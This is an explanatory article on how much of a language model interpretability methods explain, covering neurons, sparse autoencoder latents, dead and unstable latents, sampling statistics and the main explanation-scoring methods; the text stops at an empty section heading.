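# How much of a model do interpretability scores cover?

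## What it means to say a model is partly explained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of neural networks compute their outputs. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the model's internal rules by adjusting billions of numbers until the predictions are good. To learn what those numbers do, researchers usually break the model into small parts, write a short explanation of each, and check how well the explanation predicts the part's activity. Large models have too many parts for people to do this by hand, so other language models now write and check most of the explanations.

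Explanations of a model are nearly always partial, with some parts explained well and others poorly or not at all. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but has shifted over the past year towards nearer-term safety work. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. How far the decomposition has got is hard to state, because "explained" and "the model" can each mean several things.

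### Neurons, and why many of them look mixed

Language models process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, whose hidden units are called neurons. For every token, a neuron combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. When the activation is large, the neuron "fires" and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream, the running vector that later layers take as input. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces 512 activations per token, which together form a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

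A neuron is easier to interpret when it stands for one recognisable property of the text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seemed rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical counterexample in a small language model, a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

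The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the activation space, spread over many neurons. A space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so the features interfere only a little, and if each feature is rarely present, the interference seldom matters. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks that were given five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, although they then interfered with each other.

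Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation of it, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. That explanation is now in dispute. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the mixed neurons in the early image model came from faults in its architecture and from weak tools. It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Linsefors's *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

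The dispute over whether neurons are legible matters for coverage because the answer determines what has to be explained. If neurons are legible, a researcher can explain them directly, but otherwise the researcher first has to find parts that are easier to interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

The standard way to look for better parts is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation vector from a small selection out of a large stock of learned directions. Bricken and colleagues write the approximation as

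x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation vector for one token, b is a constant vector (the bias), dᵢ is the i-th learned direction and fᵢ(x) is a number for how strongly that direction is active on this token. One direction together with its activation is a latent. An encoder computes the fᵢ from x and sets most of them to zero, and a decoder adds up the directions that remain. Training rewards the SAE for a small reconstruction error and, in the original version, penalises the total size of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

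Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its SAE has a bias of zero and three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). On some token, the neurons' activations are (3.1, 3.9). If the SAE sets the third latent to 5 and the other two to zero, it reconstructs the activations as (3, 4). One latent then represents the activations of both neurons, except for an error of (0.1, −0.1), which no explanation of a latent covers.

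Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. Their main SAE had 4,096 latents, one of which fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. They chose this latent because Arabic script is easy to detect by computer, so it is a better example than most.

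A transcoder has sparse latents like an SAE, but it predicts a component's output from the component's input instead of reconstructing a vector. It can therefore replace an MLP layer, and its latents describe what the layer computes. Researchers can explain neurons and latents one at a time, and "unit" here means either.

### How a unit gets its explanation

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) explain SAE latents and score the explanations in three steps. First, they run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. Then they show a language model 40 short passages on which one latent fires, with the activating tokens marked, and ask it to explain the latent. Finally, they give a language model acting as scorer that explanation and other passages, only some of which activate the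 latent, and measure how well the scorer can tell which ones do.

One latent in the paper by Paulo and colleagues fires on phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer's text describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A scorer given only that text should pick out a new passage about going back to something and reject one about frozen pizzas. The better the scorer does, the higher the explanation score. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing the explanations costs $200 per million latents, which is why it is now feasible to score whole SAEs.

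The passages chosen in the second step affect what the explanation covers. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest activations often writes a concise, specific explanation that fits only those cases, while one given a sample from the whole range can write an explanation too broad to be useful. For example, "Arabic script" describes the Arabic latent's strong activations almost perfectly but its weak ones poorly.

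### Three shares that one figure can blur

Bricken and colleagues asked how much of the MLP layer their latents explained, and called this the question "we're least able to answer". One version of the question was what fraction of the layer's contribution to the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, they had made interpretable. Others were how much of the model's behaviour they could understand and, if there is a definite set of true features, what fraction of those features they had found.

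The simplest figure to produce is the share of units that have good explanations. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, an older and much smaller system, and found just over 1,000 whose explanations scored at least 0.8, or about a third of one per cent. The model's design fixes its number of neurons, but whoever trains an SAE chooses the number of latents, and could pick 512 or 131,072 for the same layer. A share of latents also differs from a share of true features, since an SAE could have an excellent explanation for every latent and still miss most of what the model represents. The number of units counted as explained can vary too, and Cammarata notes that the 90% estimate depends on how far down into weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single job.

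Units also differ enormously in how much they contribute to the model's output, so a second figure measures the share of the activations, or of the loss, that explained units account for. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those sub-networks to zero on each pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. An explanation that fits a neuron's strong activations may therefore account for most of what the neuron contributes. The result does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable, because a neuron that is weak on one token can be strong on the next.

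Percentages of this sort can also make a larger model look simpler when it leaves far more to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

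SAE latents also fail to reconstruct some of a model's activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper on language model circuits, reports that the share of variation in Gemma-2-2B's activations that the SAEs left unexplained on its task prompts ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. Even perfect explanations of every latent at layer 22 would therefore cover less than half of the variation there. A good reconstruction also does not guarantee a good explanation. Bricken and colleagues report that their main SAE preserved 79% of the MLP layer's benefit to the loss, but that figure includes the contribution of every latent, including any that nobody could interpret.

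A method can also explain activations without explaining individual units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn a whole activation vector into text and another to turn the text back into a vector. This method has no share of units to report, but one can still measure how much of the original activation the reconstructed vector preserves.

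Behaviour is the hardest of the three to account for, because most explanations describe when a unit fires but not what its firing does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be preparing the model for a capital letter or counting sentences. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the token "John" both in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in prompts about a password cracker called John the Ripper. An automatically written description of what makes that neuron fire doesn't mention the name.

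*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the 0.6% of neurons whose explanations GPT-4 had scored highest, treating each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron would fire. These predictions were right 64% of the time and caught only half of the actual firings. Interventions on the neurons found no evidence that they had the causal role the explanations suggested. The study used GPT-2-era neurons and 2023 explanations, and both models and explanations have improved since. Even so, a high score for predicting a neuron's activity isn't evidence about its effects, which have to be tested separately.

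*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reaches a similar view. It separates whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the intended structure, whether the descriptions of its latents predict anything, whether an explanation identifies computations the model uses, and whether the latents are useful for some task. Success on one does not imply success on another.

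Tigges and colleagues report several figures that a summary could easily confuse. Besides the 2.9% rise in loss, they report that their descriptions predict whether a neuron will fire on a passage with 95% accuracy against random text. They also report that, within the range of strong activations, simulating neurons from the descriptions recovers 73% of the recoverable damage done by removing them. Neither the 95% nor the 73% is the portion of the model that has been explained. The 95% is an accuracy, not a share of neurons or behaviour, and the 73% concerns the effects of single neurons where they fire strongly.

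### Why a mean hides the distribution

Even when the question is only about units, one number can describe very different situations. As an invented example, suppose two sets of ten units have explanation scores on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect).

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in order | 0.46, 0.47, 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22, 0.25, 0.93, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97 |
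| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.235 |
| 0.2 quantile | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 quantile | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Units scoring at least 0.7 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Units scoring at least 0.4 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Every unit in Set A has a mediocre explanation. In Set B, four units have excellent explanations and six have almost none, so no unit scores near the set's mean of 0.50.

The median is the middle score, with half the units on either side. For ten units, it is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth scores. In Set B the median is low, so we can tell from it that the typical unit is badly explained, but not that four units are explained well. Quantiles mark other points in the order. A fifth of the units score at or below the 0.2 quantile, and four fifths score at or below the 0.8 quantile. These two quantiles are close together in Set A and far apart in Set B, where the scores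 split into a high group and a low group. The tails are the two ends of the distribution. They matter more in a large model than in a list of ten, since the worst 1% of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons is about 3,000 neurons.

The last two rows of the table matter most for claims about coverage. With a passing line at 0.7, coverage is 0% for Set A and 40% for Set B. Lowering the line to 0.4 raises Set A to 100% and leaves Set B at 40%. The scores are the same in both cases, so a coverage figure can support either ranking unless it comes with its passing line and a reason for choosing that line. The scores also don't measure how much each unit contributes. Measured by share of total activation, Set B is mostly explained if its four good units produce 90% of the total, and mostly unexplained if they produce 10%.

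Papers still report only mean scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model built so that few of its neurons fire at once. It had GPT-4o-mini explain 100 randomly chosen neurons, then use each explanation to predict whether the neuron would be active or silent on each of 20 new passages. Mean accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.565 for a small conventional model and 0.5 for guessing. This is strong evidence that the sparse model's neurons are easier to explain on average. But the mean would be about the same if all 100 neurons scored near 0.87 or if 73 scored 1.0 and 27 scored 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.82 to 0.91. If it reflects variation between the neurons, its width implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.23, about three times what chance alone would produce with 20 passages per neuron, so the scores are probably quite spread out. The mean and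 the interval are not enough to work out how many of those neurons score near 0.5.

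## Deciding which units to count

A coverage figure is a share of some set of units, so researchers have to choose the set before they can work out the share. For neurons the choice is fairly easy, since a model has a fixed number of them. SAE latents are harder. Some never fire, others fire too seldom for anyone to test an explanation, and a second training run would produce a different set. Published scores therefore often cover only some of an SAE's latents, and the pass rate among those can be well above the coverage of the whole SAE:

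coverage of all units = share of units scored × share of scored units that pass

### Latents that fire too rarely to score

Paulo and colleagues recorded how often latents fired in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents. Over 10 million tokens from the RedPajama-v2 dataset, an average of 30% of the latents in each layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. Two hundred firings is not many for explaining a latent and testing the explanation. When comparing ways of writing explanations, the team gave the explainer 40 activating passages per latent and tested the explanation on 100 activating passages, and a latent can fire several times in one passage.

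Suppose that 30% of latents fired too rarely to score, including 15% that never fired, and that 80% of the scored latents passed. Then 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of all latents are shown to be explained. The true share could be as high as 86%, if every unscored latent would have passed. Excluding only the latents that never fired from the total gives 66%. The same scores can therefore be reported as 80%, 66% or 56%, depending on which latents are counted.

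Coverage also depends on the choice of text. On the Pile, a dataset closer to the SAEs' training data, only 15% of the latents fired fewer than 200 times and 1% never fired. With the same 80% pass rate, coverage of all latents would rise from 56% to 68%, even if the explanations were no better. Improving the explanations until 90% of the scored latents passed would raise the original 56% only to 63%.

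Passage length also changes the count. Paulo and colleagues first used 256-token passages, although the SAEs had been trained on 1,024-token passages. When they switched to 1,024 tokens, the share of latents that never fired on RedPajama-v2 fell from 15% to 5%.

Requiring a minimum number of firings excludes a larger share of latents in larger SAEs. In the Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 16,000 latents, around 10% fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2, compared with 30% in the larger SAE. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more latents specific to its training data. A study that compares the two on scored latents alone leaves out three times as large a share of the larger SAE.

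### Dead latents

A latent is called dead if it never fires on the data, so the label depends on how much data the researchers used. If a latent fires on a fraction r of tokens, independently from one token to the next, its chance of not firing over N tokens is about e^(−rN). A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of looking dead in a sample of 10 million. Real firings come in clusters, since a latent for an obscure topic may fire dozens of times in one document and nowhere else. This makes a latent more likely to look dead than one that fires independently at the same average rate. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses synthetic data, some latents counted as dead did fire, but at intervals much longer than the window for declaring them dead.

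The best-known high rates come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They called a latent dead if it never fired over 10 million tokens. An average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, which limits how often the average latent can have fired in that sample. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

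| Latents in the SAE | Dead | Live latents | Most firings possible for the average latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million | 2,900 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | 720 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million | 90 |

The largest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. If 80% of its live latents had good explanations, those would be 28% of all its latents. Some of the 65% counted as dead may just fire rarely, because 10 million tokens is a short sample for an SAE whose average latent fires at most 90 times in it.

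High death rates are not inevitable, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found by training SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of model. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced most of the difference to the average activation vector, μ. To decide whether a latent fires, the encoder multiplies the activation vector x by the latent's weights w, and the result has to be positive. It splits into two parts:

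w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Suppose one entry of x stays near 1,000 on every token while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that entry starts at about −10, and hardly any token can lift it above zero. If a latent never fires, training has no signal to correct its weights. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean μ from x beforehand cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

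Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents for every language model they tried. This suggests that a high death rate reflects the training method more than the model under study, though SAEs with tens of millions of latents may not achieve the same result. Another remedy is to add a training term that pushes dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, this term cut the share of dead latents from 29.4% to 0.4% in an SAE with 9,216 latents. The second figure is an average of 38 dead latents over three training runs, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 116, so the remaining rate is uncertain even though the drop is clear.

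Even if an SAE has no dead latents, many of its latents can fire too rarely to score. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with up to a million latents, and the sparsest aim for 10 active latents per token. Over 10 million tokens, a million-latent SAE with that target would have 100 million firings, or about 100 per latent on average. At most half of the latents could reach 200 firings, so a researcher who set that minimum would have to leave the rest unscored or use much more text.

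### What the usual exclusions do

Researchers often remove some latents before scoring the rest. Bricken and colleagues began with 4,096 latents and removed 168 that were silent on all 100 million examples, then another 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties. Their results for the typical latent describe the remaining 3,636, or 89% of the SAE. If 80% of those passed, they would make up 71% of all the latents in the SAE.

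Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents, lists the scoring settings for a smaller SAE on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. The settings include a "dead latent threshold" of 15 and a sample of 1,000 latents. A count of dead latents under this threshold is not comparable with a count of latents that never activate over 100 million examples.

| Group left out | Usual reason | Effect on the figure |
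|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | They have no activations to explain | Raises coverage, sometimes greatly in large SAEs |
| Latents with too few examples | There are not enough passages to write and test an explanation | Raises coverage, and favours large SAEs over small ones |
| Clusters of very rare latents | They look like faults of training | Raises coverage, and may discard rare but real features along with the faults |
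| Units whose scoring failed | They have no valid score | Raises coverage, especially if poor explanations cause the failures |

Each exclusion raises the figure because it removes from the denominator units that would otherwise count as unexplained. Excluding dead latents is fair because they contribute nothing to the reconstruction that would need explaining. Excluding rare latents is harder to justify, since a monitor for dangerous behaviour, for example, might depend on latents that seldom fire in ordinary text.

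A unit can still be counted when its score can't be computed. Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict each latent's activations from its explanation, then measured the correlation between the predicted and real activations. When Claude predicted the same value everywhere, the correlation was undefined, so they gave the latent a score of zero. This keeps the latent in the count and lowers the average slightly.

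### How far a sample can be trusted

Scoring every latent is often too expensive, so researchers score a random sample and extend the result to the rest. Suppose 20 latents fail in a sample of 200. The best estimate of the failure rate is 10%, but another sample might have contained 15 failures or 26. The Wilson interval gives a range of rates that fit the sample. With p for the observed rate, n for the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

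[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If 20 of 200 sampled latents fail, the interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%, or about 4,800 to 11,000 failures in an SAE with 73,728 latents. A sample of 1,000 latents with the same failure rate would narrow the interval to between 8.3% and 12.0%. The width depends almost entirely on the sample size, so sampling 200 latents gives nearly the same interval for an SAE with 73,728 latents as for one with 34 million.

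A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 0% and 100%, where authors often want to make their strongest claims. If none of 200 sampled latents failed, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would extend to 1.9%, which allows for about 1,400 failures in the same SAE.

Small samples also tend to miss rare problems. If one latent in a thousand has a serious fault, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no faulty latents, even though the full SAE has about 74. Finding the worst explanations takes a much larger sample than estimating their average quality.

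The interval covers only the units that could have been sampled. If researchers first removed the rarest 30% of the 73,728 latents and then found 20 failures in a sample of 200, the interval would be about 3,400 to 7,700 failures among the remaining 51,600. The other 22,000 latents would still have no score. That exclusion leaves far more latents in doubt than the sampling does, but the interval reflects only sampling error. Similarly, an interval based on a sample from one layer does not cover other layers, which can differ widely. Simon and colleagues found that death rates in the protein model ESM3 ranged from under 20% to over 80% between layers.

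The unscored latents may pass less often than the scored ones. In work on repeated training runs, latents that fire less often tend to have worse explanations. Those studies cover latents common enough to score, so the gap for the rarest ones is unknown.

### A different seed gives different latents

Scores for every latent in an SAE still describe only one training run. A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are identical,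 and 0 means they are at right angles.

Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. The latents without a match were generally those that fired least often.

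An unmatched latent can still have a good explanation. One such latent fires on definite articles and other common words in formal and legal text, and its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1 on a detection test, in which a language model judges whether passages activate the latent. The closest counterpart in the other SAE fires on punctuation and short connecting words, and its explanation scored 0.46. If the researchers had trained only the second SAE, they would have missed a latent they could explain well.

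Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this in more detail using 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. These SAEs look more consistent than those of Paulo and Belrose, perhaps partly because a match required only the decoder directions to agree.

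Stable latents reached a perfect detection score, meaning 14 correct answers on 14 passages, about 4.5 times as often as unstable ones. The gap looks much smaller at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues list 6,547 stable and 1,020 unstable latents with scores above 0.7, which would be roughly 77% and 64% of the two groups if they scored every latent. At that threshold, leaving out the unstable latents would barely change this SAE's coverage.

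The two groups also respond to different things. Explanations of unstable latents often mention fragments of words, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while those of stable latents more often describe phrases or grammatical roles. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

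Taken together, the directions of unstable latents fill much the same region of the activation space in every run, so these latents are not simply noise. However, each SAE divides the region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed in a small artificial example that this can happen when several true features share a few dimensions. A list of explained latents then reflects one of several possible divisions, and another run could give a different list of similar quality.

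With longer training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE makes a bigger difference. The SAEs above are TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, in this case 64. An older type, which penalises the total activation instead, had only 0.3% unstable latents at a similar sparsity. But it reconstructed the activations less well, accounting for 83% of their variance compared with 89% for TopK.

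The amount of training data also changes which latents an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched a latent in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference at both sizes. Explanation scores did not rise consistently with more data and sometimes fell. Two SAEs can therefore have similar reconstructions and similar average explanation scores while sharing few latents.

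Choosing different latents can raise the average score without changing the model or the scoring method. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE out of latents that recurred across many runs and trained it briefly. Its mean explanation score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for a standard SAE, and its reconstruction was almost as good. Someone who measures coverage on a single SAE can't tell how much of the result depends on that run. For each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues provide extra seeds for one combination of SAE size and sparsity, so researchers can score several runs at that setting and report how much coverage varies.

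## Scoring a single unit

Researchers have several tests of how well a scorer can predict a unit's activity from an explanation of that unit, and the same explanation can score 0.97 on one test and 0.19 on another.

### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in its 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons. The scorer reads the explanation and a passage, then predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predicted activations p:

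r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The bars stand for averages over all tokens. Suppose a unit's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 get a perfect score of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale. Predictions of 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 get 0.61, because they wrongly include the fifth token. A useless explanation should score about 0, and Paulo and colleagues found a median of −0.02 for random explanations.

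Simulation scores depend heavily on predicting where in a text a latent fires. One latent in Gemma 2 9B has an explanation about web addresses that contain query parameters. The scorer could identify these addresses but not which parts of them the latent fires on, so the explanation scored 0.19 on simulation and 0.97 on an easier test called fuzzing. Simulation scores also depend on the scorer's ability. On a set of about 100 latents, the median was 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer and 0.26 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

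### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE latent is inactive on nearly all text, so an explanation mainly has to predict whether the latent fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat the explanation as a classifier that sorts passages into activating and non-activating ones.

In detection, the scorer sees five passages at a time and answers yes or no to whether each one activates the latent. The score is the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 0.5 if half the passages activate the latent, and random explanations had a median of 0.51. But if 10 of 14 passages don't activate it, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 0.71 without reading the explanation.

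Fuzzing also tests whether the explanation picks out the right tokens. The scorer is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are correct. In an early version from July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, marked five passages correctly and two incorrectly for each tenth of the latent's activation range. A scorer that accepted every marking would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on correctly marked passages and its accuracy on incorrectly marked ones, which would be 50% for such a scorer.

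An explanation can score well on fuzzing by naming the right tokens, even if it is vague about their context. For example, one latent's explanation describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as such a verb. But it scored only 0.43 on detection, because verbs like that appear in most passages and so are little help in telling which ones activate the latent.

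### Embedding and surprisal

Embedding and surprisal scoring rank passages by how well they fit the explanation. The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen silent one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Suppose three activating passages get fit values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and three silent ones get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The activating passage has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

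Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each passage into vectors, then measures fit as the cosine similarity between them. This takes little compute, but the score depends more on a passage's general subject than on particular words. For example, one latent fires on "plus" and similar connectives, in sentences about anything from installation costs to potato bread. Its explanation scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because the sentences have no subject in common.

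Surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the passage. For a passage x and an explanation z, the fit is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is the stock explanation "Various unrelated sentences". Paulo and colleagues think this method needs more work. Its scores agree fairly well with embedding scores but hardly at all with simulation, with a rank correlation of 0.15.

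### Intruder detection

A latent can score low on any of these tests because it has no clear pattern or because the explainer failed to put its pattern into words. To separate these causes, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) leaves the explanation out of the test. The evaluator sees five short passages, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to find the intruder. The score is the share of intruders found, and random guessing gives 20%.

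The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents in a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, and found the intruder 64% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with theirs, where 1 means both sets of scores rank the latents in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Each latent's human score is rough because it rests on only 10 to 20 trials. With 15 trials, a latent with a true rate of 64% would often score anywhere from 50% to 75%.

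A good intruder score shows that the latent's passages have something in common that an evaluator can see. The score doesn't measure whether the published explanation captures this shared feature, so it cannot count towards coverage by itself. It is more useful for identifying poor explanations. If a latent scores well on intruder detection but badly on fuzzing, a better explanation probably exists.

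*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses neither an explanation nor a language model judge. It compares a latent's activations on pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. It produces one score for a whole SAE, so it does not show which latents are explained. Its scores initially had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with those from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. The correlation rose to 0.71 after the team added a term and tuned the setting that controls it to improve the match.

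### Intervention scoring

All the methods so far test when a unit fires. Intervention scoring tests what its firing does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues take prompts that end where the latent first fires, and let the model continue each one twice, once normally and once with the latent artificially strengthened. A second language model then reads each continuation and estimates how likely the explanation z is as a description of what the text has been made to contain more of. The score is

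S = average of [log p(z | strengthened text) − log p(z | normal text)]

An unrelated explanation should gain little from the change. The control shuffles the same explanations among the latents, and the real explanations score clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

A strong enough intervention can make almost any latent look interpretable, because the model starts producing the same output whatever the prompt. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. The method also doesn't measure when the latent activates in ordinary text.

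One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score is 0.6. Although its effect is easy to describe, it would fall below most pass marks for detection. In the same layer, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores.

A similar gap appears when researchers compare whole SAEs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each SAE's average explanation score with how well its latents could steer the model's output. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, so the SAE with the higher explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship disappeared when they kept only the latents with the largest effects on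 the next token.

### Cost and agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs below for testing each latent on 100 passages, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for simulation, detection and fuzzing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about nine times as much for most of these methods. Simulation is cheaper if the scorer predicts all the tokens in one pass, but that requires token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

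| Method | Chance level | Cost per 100,000 latents | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.5 | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation, one pass | 0 | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Simulation, token by token | 0 | $18,700 | not reported separately |
| Detection | 0.5 | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.5 | not reported | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.5 | about $50 | 0.32 |

For the last column, people rated how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation). With only 81 explanations, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.72. The data do not settle the order of the top three methods, but they suggest that embedding and surprisal agree less with human judgement. The ratings are also limited because a rater who checks an explanation against one passage at a time cannot tell whether it would also fit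 thousands of passages on which the latent does not activate.

Researchers can therefore choose between fuzzing, detection and simulation based on cost. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method, since each fails in a different way. Fuzzing and simulation are a poor pair because their scores largely agree, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75. Detection and simulation scores agree less, with a correlation of 0.44.

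### How the choice of passages changes a score

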